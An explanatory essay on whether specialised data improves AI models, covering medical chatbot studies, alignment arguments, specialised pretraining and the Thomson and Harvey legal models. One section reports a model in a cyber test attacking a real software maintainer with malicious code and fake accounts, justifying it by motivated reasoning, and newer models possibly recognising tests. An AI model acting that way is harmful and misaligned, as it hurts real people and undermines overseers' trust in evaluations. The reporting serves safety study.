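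In response, the researchers added the 100 real queries, which had never been public. They replaced the single marker with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, although these were also the models under test. They dropped their statistical comparison of specialised and general models as groups, because two products and three models were too few. They also limited their conclusion about scale to "particular tasks". They replied to the browser problem by saying that the clinical tools offered no public API. The reviewer accepted this, but wrote that some circularity remained and that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary.

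The change in marking seems to have had a large effect. OpenEvidence's HealthBench score fell from 74.3 in the preprint to 62.6 in the final version, and UpToDate's fell from 75.2 to 61.3. The researchers had collected the tools' answers in autumn 2025 and repeated the queries only for the new test, so they probably marked the same answers both times. On MedQA and HealthBench, they therefore compared clinical tools from autumn 2025 with general models from February 2026. Another reviewer had warned that such tests partly measure how new a model is.

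That reviewer also asked whether the general models' lead might be temporary. The researchers replied that it might be, and that specialised tuning and well-chosen sources could become more valuable if the returns to scale diminish. They offered to describe their results as a snapshot.

### OpenEvidence's reply

OpenEvidence attacked the paper on social media and in a letter to the journal demanding a retraction and an apology. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* sets out the company's main criticisms. The company argued that general models had already been exposed to the benchmark questions and answers, and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary points of style. It gave an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20 percent worse for leaving out a particular email header. It also pointed out that the researchers had added the real queries only after reviewers complained. Kucharski checked this last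 point against the review record and found it accurate, although peer review is meant to prompt such improvements.

The criticism about contamination applies to MedQA and HealthBench, but contamination can't explain the result on the real queries. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, Palmer (2026) reports OpenEvidence's complaint that the researchers did not explain how they selected those queries. Wolters Kluwer called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published the rating rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set.

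The company also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the NYU researchers had asked for access to OpenEvidence's API to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. In the preprint, Oermann also disclosed consulting for Google, whose model came first in two of the three final tests. These interests are a reason for someone else to repeat the study, but they don't explain why all twelve clinicians, who were not told the systems' names, preferred the general models. Some of the clinicians may still have recognised OpenEvidence from its layout, because the researchers chose not to make the replies uniform in length or format.

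OpenEvidence's own use of benchmarks weakens its complaint about them. In 2025 it advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. Daniel Nadler, its chief executive, told Palmer in July 2026 that the study compared models trained on the test answers with one that had made "the active choice not to." About six weeks later, the company's new Darwin model scored 100 percent on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). This put a specialist company back in the lead on a test where general models had just beaten it. By OpenEvidence's own criticism of MedQA, the score is weak evidence of how useful Darwin is to a doctor.

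### Different questions, opposite results

Palmer reports that three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. In the resulting study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty without knowing which system had written which answer. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

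The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25 percentage points, Claude and Gemini about minus 2, and GPT-5.5 minus 21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its lead on accuracy held among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account, and in comparisons where its answer was the shorter one.

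OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and published the data, which limits what OpenEvidence could have influenced. Only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians contacted finished the survey, so those who did may not be typical.

The source of the questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Vishwanath and colleagues used questions that clinicians had asked GPT, and Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In each study, the winner was the kind of system the questions had been written for. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones much longer. Doctors may also take different problems to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak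 that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

How answers are judged also matters. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence was far behind the general models on HealthBench, but when Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions, it led on accuracy by 14 points. The studies used different samples and model versions. They also judged answers differently, with AI models applying rubrics in one study and physicians comparing whole answers in the other.

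A third study, the July 2026 version of Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often a system's advice could cause severe harm, either by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something important. It used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variations on them. According to Palmer, four clinical tools including OpenEvidence made such errors in 2.9 to 5.4 percent of cases, and general models did so in 8.9 to 24.6 percent. Most of the errors were omissions, the same weakness that NYU's clinicians had noticed in OpenEvidence. Nadler criticised this study too. He complained to Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that it had not been peer reviewed, which is also true of the study by Feng and colleagues that favoured his company.

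In these results, whether general models outperform specialised medical products depends on who asked the questions, what the judges looked for and which versions the researchers tested.

### What a contest between products can show about training data

OpenEvidence and UpToDate rely heavily on retrieval from medical articles and guidelines. According to TechTarget, neither company publishes its underlying model or its training methods. A poor answer from OpenEvidence may come from a weak underlying model, but it may also come from a well-trained medical model if the search found the wrong article or hidden instructions made the reply too brief.

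Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these happened. They cite research showing that retrieval can make answers worse when the system finds the wrong material or the model combines it badly with what it learned in training. Oermann told Palmer that the companies advertise retrieval and good content as improvements, and that his team wanted to test that claim. The study is a reasonable check of the claim as it applies to products, but it can't isolate the effect of retrieval because the general models also had search tools switched on.

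In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues gave general models a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, and the models' scores improved. The same prompt made the clinical tools worse, probably because they already had carefully written instructions. The clinical tools stayed ahead as a group, but part of their original lead came from instructions that anyone could add to a general model.

The *Nature Medicine* result is weak evidence that medical training data has no value, and the two later studies are equally weak evidence that it has some value.

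### Data that never becomes public

Private data gives specialists a better answer to the scale argument than any of these test results. The argument assumes that general models will eventually train on all the data that specialists use. That is plausible for journals, statutes and company filings, but much less so for hospital records, a law firm's files or the private labels that Bridgewater collected from its investors. Even a much larger general model can't learn a fact that is missing from its training data and can't be inferred from it.

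In medicine, Wu and colleagues write, privacy and governance rules limit AI laboratories' access to real clinical data. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a test of 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from such data. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical paperwork. Lack of access to similar records is one possible reason, but the tasks may simply be harder than exam questions.

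The NYU researchers, whose paper became the best-known evidence for general models, accept some of this. According to TechTarget, they suggest that hospitals develop their own models from institutional data and use general models alongside them for less sensitive work. In the review file, they also cite research arguing that general models are not clinical enough for hospital operations. For example, which patients a hospital is likely to readmit depends on its wards, staff and local population as well as on medicine.

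But secrecy alone doesn't make data valuable. A hospital's notes on treating pneumonia largely repeat what textbooks teach, and a general model may have learned that part without the notes. An AI developer can also license similar records or hire doctors to write new examples. As with Bridgewater's labels, the owner's advantage is safest where the data records something particular to that owner.

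Even then, the owner may not need to train a model. A hospital could let the newest general model search its records when answering a question, giving the model access to data that its developer has never seen. Training is more useful when the valuable part is a pattern spread over thousands of cases, which no single retrieved document contains. In that case, a new general model need not make the data obsolete, because the hospital can train the next open-weight model on the same records and benefit from the improvements in general models.

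## The case that knowing what people want does not make a model act on it

The second objection to specialised data starts from the difference between understanding people's needs and serving them. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may get very accurate predictions of which patients will be readmitted. The hospital could use the same predictions to arrange follow-up visits or to steer expensive patients towards other hospitals, and they would be equally accurate in both cases.

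### The argument in steps

Predicting what people want is a capability, so more data about people can improve it. How a model uses its predictions depends on the behaviour that training rewarded, so it may act the same way even when it predicts better.

Take the legal assistant whose client asks whether to sue a former business partner. Suppose the firm trains it by reinforcement learning with fees as the reward, and a lawsuit brings in £90,000 while a settlement brings in £10,000. The firm then trains it on thousands of client letters, and it becomes much better at telling when a client would prefer to settle. The reward hasn't changed, so training still favours recommending the lawsuit. The letters could even make matters worse, because they also help the assistant predict which clients will agree to sue and what wording will persuade them.

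Whether the data improves the assistant's conduct depends on the reward. If the reward were instead based on the client's opinion of the advice a year later, the same letters would probably help, because an assistant that recognised the client's wishes would score higher.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

This argument is older than large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* about a machine that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes she were further from its centre, and the machine may throw her out of it. The wish did not specify that she should be alive and unhurt, or many other conditions that nobody would think to list.

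Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in 2013 that being intelligent enough to know what a person meant would not make a machine act on it. A programmer has to give the machine a goal before it understands people, and that goal continues to drive its actions however well it later understands them. The programmer can't solve this by telling the machine to become friendly once it is clever enough, because that instruction also has to be written in code before the machine can tell what "friendly" means.

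Language models are built in a different order. Pretraining gives them a good grasp of ordinary human concepts, and developers shape most of their conduct afterwards. When a developer refers to kindness or a client's interests, the model already has some idea of what those words mean. This removes one of the obstacles Bensinger described, but it doesn't make the model act kindly or in the client's interests.

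### What GPT-4 changed, according to Barnett

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) made the best-known case that language models should change the older view. Barnett accepted that understanding human values is different from caring about them, and did not argue that GPT-4 cared about them. The post was about a task between the two, which MIRI called value identification. The task is to build a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards.

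A machine that merely understands people doesn't provide a human value function, because it might lie about its judgements or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, told good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person, and usually did what its user meant instead of what the user literally said. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate human value function.

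Barnett also argued that MIRI had expected this part to be hard. An instruction can fail because its wording doesn't capture what the person meant, or because the recipient doesn't want to obey. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The broom fails in the first way, because its goal leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. Barnett read Bensinger's genie the same way, as a machine that pursues the goal it was given too exactly.

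Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because developers would have to put something that complex into the machine's preferences, and they had no reliable way to put in even something simple. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, but they are not the main obstacle to building it. Soares had made a similar point in a passage that Barnett quoted: an AI would of course learn about human values by reading and watching people, and "the hard bit is in making it care."

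Bensinger joked that a program can dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. This also takes very little code, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another participant objected that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model doing the work already has the context.

Both sides agree that understanding what people want is not enough to make a model act on it. They disagree about how much a model that judges outcomes well helps developers train one that acts well. With current models it probably does help, because developers can use it as a reward model, and a reward model that understands clients can reward advice that serves them. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for systems much more capable than their developers, because nobody could check whether high scores still reflected good conduct.

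### Why training might correct beliefs more reliably than goals

Bensinger also gave a reason to expect understanding to improve faster than conduct. Failed predictions expose a machine's false beliefs, and a flaw in reasoning that spoils its predictions about economics will tend to spoil its predictions about chemistry too. Wrong goals aren't exposed this way, because a machine that is indifferent to human welfare can predict the stars just as well.

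The commenter 1a3orn replied that this depends on what developers put into training. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct just as it penalises factual mistakes. A developer who teaches a model not to lie can add cases where lying would be right, and training will then penalise an overly simple rule. Bensinger answered that a model could score well for the wrong reason. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi, and believed that pleasing its programmers would help it do so, would get the same rewards as one that shared their aims.

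Another commenter restated the problem in terms of simplicity. Suppose that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the rewarded behaviour, and that a goal which takes k bits to specify has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. For two goals that fit the training equally well, the odds are:

P(serve clients) / P(win high ratings) = 2^(k_ratings − k_clients)

If serving clients takes 40 bits to specify and winning high ratings takes 30, the odds against the model learning the first goal are about 1,000 to 1. Better data about people gives the model a richer picture of the world, which makes both goals easier to specify. But if the figures fall to 25 and 15 bits, the odds stay the same. The data helps only if it reduces the first figure by more than the second. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real model, and the order of training also affects which goal the model learns,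 so the formula is useful mainly for showing why a better understanding of people need not favour the goal that developers want.

People also disagree about whether current models have goals in the relevant sense. One critic of Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. Vojta Kovarik, who largely sides with MIRI, granted that today's models do care about people's preferences, but thought the real problem was getting powerful AIs to do so robustly, so that their concern carries over correctly to new situations and survives much stronger pressure to achieve results.

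Yudkowsky and Soares later restated the worry in a form that better fits modern training. As Joe Carlsmith summarises it in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, training leaves a model with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce rewarded behaviour but lead to disaster in unfamiliar situations or more powerful systems. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability.

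### A model that attacked people it said were real

In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published evidence of a gap between a model's answers and its actions. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

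The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replays that case in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements or pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

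After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it didn't attack any less often, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These additions gave the model better information about someone its actions would affect, as supporters hope training data about people will do on a larger scale. The model's answers improved, but its conduct stayed the same. An explicit ban changed its conduct far more than the facts did. However, the researchers put the information in the model's input and did not change its parameters, so the experiment did not test what would happen if a developer trained a model on similar information.

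A correct answer to a direct question also does not show that the model was using that knowledge when it attacked. Depending on the model tested, only 11 to 57 percent of runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the other runs, the model may have failed to consider harm that it could have explained if asked. A developer would want to distinguish this from a model that considers the harm and attacks anyway, because the two problems probably need different training.

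Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that Mythos 5 gave, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave these justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

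The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but they lacked the training information needed to test this. If they are right, a bad reward can damage a model's understanding as well as its conduct. That would count against Bensinger's claim that training reliably corrects false beliefs, because training can reward a false belief that lets a model finish its task.

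Mythos 5 was the worst case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked even though they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The rate fell to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both newer Anthropic models. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated.

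The improvement at Anthropic is also uncertain. The newer models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. They may behave better in general, or they may have become better at recognising this kind of test. All the experiments involved hacking exercises, so they provide little evidence about how often a legal or medical assistant would act against what it knows about a client or patient.

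### How training could connect the two

A model can't reliably serve interests it misunderstands. If the legal assistant thinks a client wants vindication when the client wants the dispute to end, it will recommend the lawsuit even if its training rewarded only the client's welfare. Yudkowsky accepts this much, since something has to be in the machine before the machine can prefer it. Specialised data could therefore improve alignment in a model whose main fault is not knowing what people want.

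Specialised data could also influence a model's behaviour through the reward used to train it. Developers often build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and Stephen McAleese pointed out in reply to Barnett that the reward model should then contain everything the pretrained model knows. A reward model that has learned from experienced lawyers might give a low score to a persuasive recommendation that ignores the client's wish for a quick settlement. Reinforcement learning would then make such recommendations rarer. Zhu and colleagues made a similar improvement when they corrected the reward for database queries. The developer must still have the reward model score recommendations on the client's interests and not the firm's fees.

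Training might also make a model more likely to act on what it knows, for example by teaching it the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct. Training a model to predict people's choices might have some of the same effect, but a better prediction score wouldn't be enough to show that.

A direct test would use four copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on specialised data about what people want, one to act well in a limited set of situations, one in both ways, and one in neither, using the same amount of text and training for each. They would test how well each copy predicts what new people want, and how it treats those people when its reward or its operator favours something different. The test situations would have to differ from those in training, and the models would have to be unable to tell that they were being tested. The Mythos 5 results suggest that this second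 condition is getting harder to meet.

If the copy trained only on specialised data predicted people better and treated them better than the copy with neither kind of training, understanding would have improved conduct by itself. If the data improved conduct only in the copy also trained to act well, understanding would have improved conduct only in combination with that training. If both copies trained on the data predicted people better, but neither treated them better than the matching copy without the data, the objection would hold for that model and that data.

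## Whether specialised text still adds capability to a strong general model

A company that owns a few hundred million tokens of private text usually downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on that text, because pretraining a model costs far more. In March 2026, researchers at a company that curates training data tested an alternative, which they call specialised pretraining. They made the specialised text a small share of the pretraining data, and still fine-tuned the model on that text afterwards.

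### Mixing specialised text in from the start

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on T tokens and takes a share δ of them from a specialised dataset of |D| tokens. The number of times the model goes through the dataset is:

E = Tδ / |D|

If a dataset of 300 million tokens makes up 5 percent of a 200-billion-token pretraining run, it supplies 10 billion tokens, so the model trains on each document about 33 times.

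The researchers used models with one billion parameters and three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, mathematical proofs and music (much of it tunes in text notation). They pretrained some models on general text alone and others on a mix containing 0.1 to 5 percent specialised text. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialised dataset until its predictions of held-out text stopped improving.

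| Dataset | Fall in loss on unseen specialised text | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed | Share of the gap to a larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

For music, specialised pretraining needed 1.75 times fewer tokens to match the usual method's best loss (the average prediction penalty, where lower is better). On proofs, a smaller model with specialised pretraining beat a three-billion-parameter model that the researchers had pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned.

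A 2 percent fall in loss is comparable to the gain from tripling the number of parameters, which by these figures lowered the loss by about 1 to 3.5 percent. After 200 billion tokens, specialised pretraining had also raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to six percentage points in mathematics and up to four in music theory.

Mixing works better mainly because it limits overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. In fine-tuning, every example comes from the small dataset, and the models' predictions of unseen text began to get worse after about five passes. In pretraining, at least 19 of every 20 tokens come from other sources, and training on that unrelated text keeps correcting weight changes that only help the model recite one document. A copy that had seen the music data 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during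 fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time.

Mixing specialised text into pretraining also reduces forgetting. A model that already predicts specialised text fairly well needs smaller changes in fine-tuning, so it loses less of its general knowledge. Adding general text to the fine-tuning data also helped in the music experiment, but a model fine-tuned with 10 percent general text still did much worse than one that had music in its training data from the start and was fine-tuned without general text.

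### How much repetition is too much

Repetition eventually does harm even in pretraining. The researchers found that they could describe the loss on unseen specialised text as the sum of two curves:

L(T) = (A·T⁻ᵃ + C) + B·Tᵇ

The part in brackets is the loss on the specialised text in the training data, which falls towards a floor C as training continues. The last term is the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text, which grows as the model repeats the dataset. At first the falling part dominates, and later the growing gap does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point at which more training starts to hurt:

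T* = (aA / bB)^(1/(a+b))

As an invented example, let A = 1, a = 0.3, B = 0.01 and b = 0.5, with T in billions of tokens. The turning point is then about 167 billion tokens, and it falls to about 100 billion if B rises to 0.015. In the fitted law, each exponent is a weighted average of one value for specialised text and another for general text, with weights δ and 1 − δ. A larger specialised share therefore speeds up learning but also brings on overfitting sooner.

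The researchers applied the law to runs with shares of up to 5 percent and correctly forecast that a 10 percent share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. A developer can therefore use a few short runs to choose a share.

The benefit shrinks when general text already covers the subject. Researchers trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied the amount of ordinary Japanese text in the pretraining data. When Japanese made up 0.1 percent of the general text, including translations in pretraining lowered the final loss by about 5 percent. When it made up 10 percent, including them lowered the loss by about 2 percent. For a frontier model, public law and medicine are probably more like the second case, because its training data already includes a great deal about both.

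Small datasets are also a problem. With 30 million tokens of music or fewer, the advantage faded as pretraining grew longer, and it sometimes turned into a disadvantage. For the 30-million-token dataset, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at 1 percent of the mix, worked better. This repeated the dataset about seven times. On the same schedule, a dataset of three million tokens was repeated about 67 times, and the model still overfitted.

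None of these models had more than three billion parameters. The advantage grew with size within that range, but frontier models are far larger and are trained on far more text. In practice, an owner who wants private text included in a frontier model's pretraining has to give it to the developer, and so loses the advantage of owning it. Most owners can only add their text to a model that someone else has finished.

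Training a model on a new subject late can weaken its ability in a subject it learned earlier. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 26 billion tokens of general knowledge and about 4 billion tokens of mathematics, in different arrangements. The model trained on mathematics first and general knowledge second ended with 0.8 percent on a test of school mathematics problems, nearly 18 points below its earlier score. The model trained in the reverse order scored 36.6 percent, and the one trained on a mix of both throughout scored 27.7 percent.

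Li and colleagues then kept the mixture unchanged but made each mistake in mathematics count twice as much as a mistake in general knowledge. The mathematics score rose to 38.6 percent, and the general knowledge score rose slightly too. A developer can therefore choose how often a model sees a subject separately from how strongly that subject changes the weights. Specialised pretraining sets both through the single number δ, so a developer could probably improve on it by setting them separately.

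### Teaching a finished model: Thomson

Thomson Reuters built the larger version of Thomson, released in August 2026, on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight Chinese model that already followed instructions and used tools. The company therefore had to add its text after the model had learned those skills. More next-word training tends to damage them, because the model's developer taught them last and ordinary documents don't exercise them.

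Chen and colleagues started from more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text and kept 200 billion, about 1 percent. A third of the final mix was proprietary documents, including news, contracts, regulatory filings, case law and guidance for practitioners. Another third was synthetic text that a language model produced by rewriting such documents. The remaining third was general text, such as web pages, mathematics and code, included to limit forgetting.

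One of the rewritten documents was a court opinion about prisoners who challenged their transfer to other prisons. The original is continuous prose with long strings of citations. The rewrite is a case study that describes the situation, lists the legal questions and answers each one. It states that the prisoners could not use habeas corpus to contest a transfer, and separately notes the exception for a move that sharply increases the level of custody. It ends with practice questions and answers.

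Rewriting makes the reasoning easier to learn and makes the text more like the questions and answers used late in the model's original training. It can also introduce mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text contains invented facts and plan to work on reducing them.

Even with this mix, the training damaged the model's general skills. The remedy was model merging, which takes a weighted average of every parameter before and after training:

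θ_merged = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after

A merge with α = 0.3 keeps 30 percent of the change that training made to each parameter, so a parameter that went from 0.40 to 0.60 is set to 0.46. This can keep much of the benefit of training while undoing most of the damage. Suppose the old parameters are the best ones for general text, the new ones are the best for legal text, and each loss rises with the square of the distance from its best point. The merged model then has α², or 9 percent, of the damage on general text and 1 − (1 − α)², or 51 percent, of the benefit on legal text. Real models aren't this tidy, so these percentages are only illustrative.

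Chen and colleagues compared many versions of this stage, varying the amount of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, the size of each update and the weight given to the trained parameters. Every version then received the same amount of later training. They also tried gentler methods without merging, such as smaller updates or less text, which did less damage but taught the model less about the target fields. After the later training, none of the gentler versions beat a model that had skipped the text. Training hard and then merging in only a small part of the change did beat that model, on both professional and general tests.

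This comparison comes closest to answering whether specialised text still helps, because the models differed only in this stage. It suggests that specialised text does help, though the size of the gain is unclear. Chen and colleagues report the results on a standardised scale, which ranks the versions but doesn't show how many more questions the best one answered correctly. Picking the best of many versions also tends to exaggerate the gain.

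The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of private text either, because a third of the mix was carefully chosen general text, which can improve a model by itself. In earlier tests on small models, using this general text instead of a public collection raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points. To find out what the private documents added, Thomson Reuters would have to repeat the training with public legal text in their place.

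### What Thomson gained

Other results for the finished model are reported as ordinary test scores. These scores include the effects of preference training and reinforcement learning, which came after training on the 200 billion tokens of text.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 78.3 |
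| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 77.8 | 75.2 |
| Long legal tasks (Harvey's benchmark) | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 55.5 | 86.9 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 57.4 |

Thomson averages 5.1 points higher than its base model across ten groups of legal tests. Nearly three-tenths of that gain comes from one group, a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, in which a model works through a file of documents and drafts something a lawyer could use. This task depends on planning and tool use as well as legal knowledge. Its coding score fell by four points, and coding is the only area in which Chen and colleagues acknowledge forgetting.

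The later training also used the private documents. A language model wrote questions that a passage could answer, and a judge then used the passage as an answer key when choosing between the replies of several models. This produces preference data without an expert having to write the questions or answers. But because both stages used the documents, the 5.1 points can't be divided between training on the documents themselves and the later training on questions about them.

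Thomson leads Claude Opus 4.8 by a tenth of a point on the legal average, which amounts to a tie. A team of about three dozen people started with an older open-weight model and matched a leading proprietary one, which is a real achievement. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under $450,000 and that of the whole project, including staff and reusable research, at about $40 million.

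Thomson compares less well with GLM-5.2, an open-weight general model from June 2026, two months before Thomson. GLM-5.2's legal average is only 0.3 points lower. A company that had switched from Qwen to GLM-5.2 would have gained almost as much in law and 12 points in coding. Critics of specialised models describe this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is even older, beats Thomson on legal reasoning by more than four points, although it does badly on Harvey's long tasks.

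Thomson Reuters could now train GLM-5.2 in the same way, but Chen and colleagues trained only Qwen models, so they have no evidence about how much a stronger model would gain. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an outside review of Thomson, calls the improvement relatively small and says the company will have to prove its products are worth the price. It also reports that CoCounsel, the Thomson Reuters legal assistant, will still use Claude and other outside models for some features.

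Another experiment suggests that the Qwen model could get most of the same improvement without the training, by drafting several answers first. Chen and colleagues had the untrained model answer each question three times and then write a final answer based on its three drafts. Across four groups of tests, three of them legal, this raised its average score from about 65.1 to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single attempt.

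Letting Qwen write several drafts recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from training, at roughly four times the running cost. A model that has never learned a legal rule usually won't discover it by writing three drafts, so most of Thomson's gain on these tests probably came from using knowledge already in Qwen more reliably. Some of the gain came from something else, because Thomson reached 73.9 when it was also allowed several drafts.

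### Thirty-five lawyers and a blind comparison

Chen and colleagues also asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors wrote 3,035 requests typical of their own work, about two-thirds of them legal. For each request, they saw two answers side by side, without knowing which system wrote each, and could choose one or neither.

On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson in 54 to 64 percent of comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26 to 33 percent. The margins were mostly narrower on general requests, where Thomson won 43 percent of comparisons against GPT-5.6 Terra and lost 40 percent.

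These leads are much larger than the test scores would suggest, but Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals could search the web. The editors also rated each answer on several qualities, and gave Thomson's legal answers 5 to 10 more points out of 100 than its rivals' for completeness and 6 to 9 more for usefulness. On legal soundness, the systems were within about two and a half points of one another, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead of Thomson. Thomson won mostly by giving fuller answers. Better sources could explain this, but so could training that rewarded completeness.

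To find out how much the tools mattered, Chen and colleagues had editors compare the full Thomson system with two reduced versions of it.

| Legal requests | Full system preferred | No preference | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Thomson with news search only | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Against Thomson with no tools | 41% | 19% | 40% |

The full system's win over the news-only version suggests that the legal databases are very valuable, but the system only tied with the version that had no tools. If the databases had improved its answers, it should have won that comparison too. Perhaps news search made legal answers worse by leading the model to rely on press reports when it would have done better from memory. Or editors who didn't check the sources may have found a confident answer from memory as good as a researched one. The full system also had detailed instructions,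 so the tools weren't the only difference.

The tie is weak evidence that training explains more of Thomson's lead than access does. If Thomson without tools is about as good as the full system, it might also beat the rivals. But no editor compared it with them, and preferences between two pairs of systems don't reliably predict the preference in a third. A better test would give the Qwen model, without the specialised training, the same databases and instructions as Thomson. The lead would come from access if lawyers liked both systems' answers equally, and from training if they clearly preferred Thomson's, although that would include training in how to present an answer.

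### Harvey tries twice

Harvey has built specialised legal models in two ways, first by adding legal text to the training data and later by giving a model practice at legal work.

According to LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024), Harvey's founders found that neither fine-tuning a model such as GPT-4 nor retrieval was good enough for case law research. OpenAI describes the general models of the time as strong at reasoning but limited in legal knowledge. Harvey and OpenAI therefore built a custom model together. They started with Delaware cases, expanded to the entire United States, and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens.

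Harvey's specialised models at first outscored general models on BigLaw Bench, the company's test of legal tasks. In 2024, Harvey reported that its assistant models, which may have differed from its case law model, produced 74 percent of an expert-quality piece of work. General models scored about 60 percent at the time, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), but in under two years a later generation that included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 reached 90 percent, 16 points above Harvey's 2024 score.

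In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that it would use models from Anthropic and Google across its platform. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, describes a shift from training custom models to ready-made workflows.

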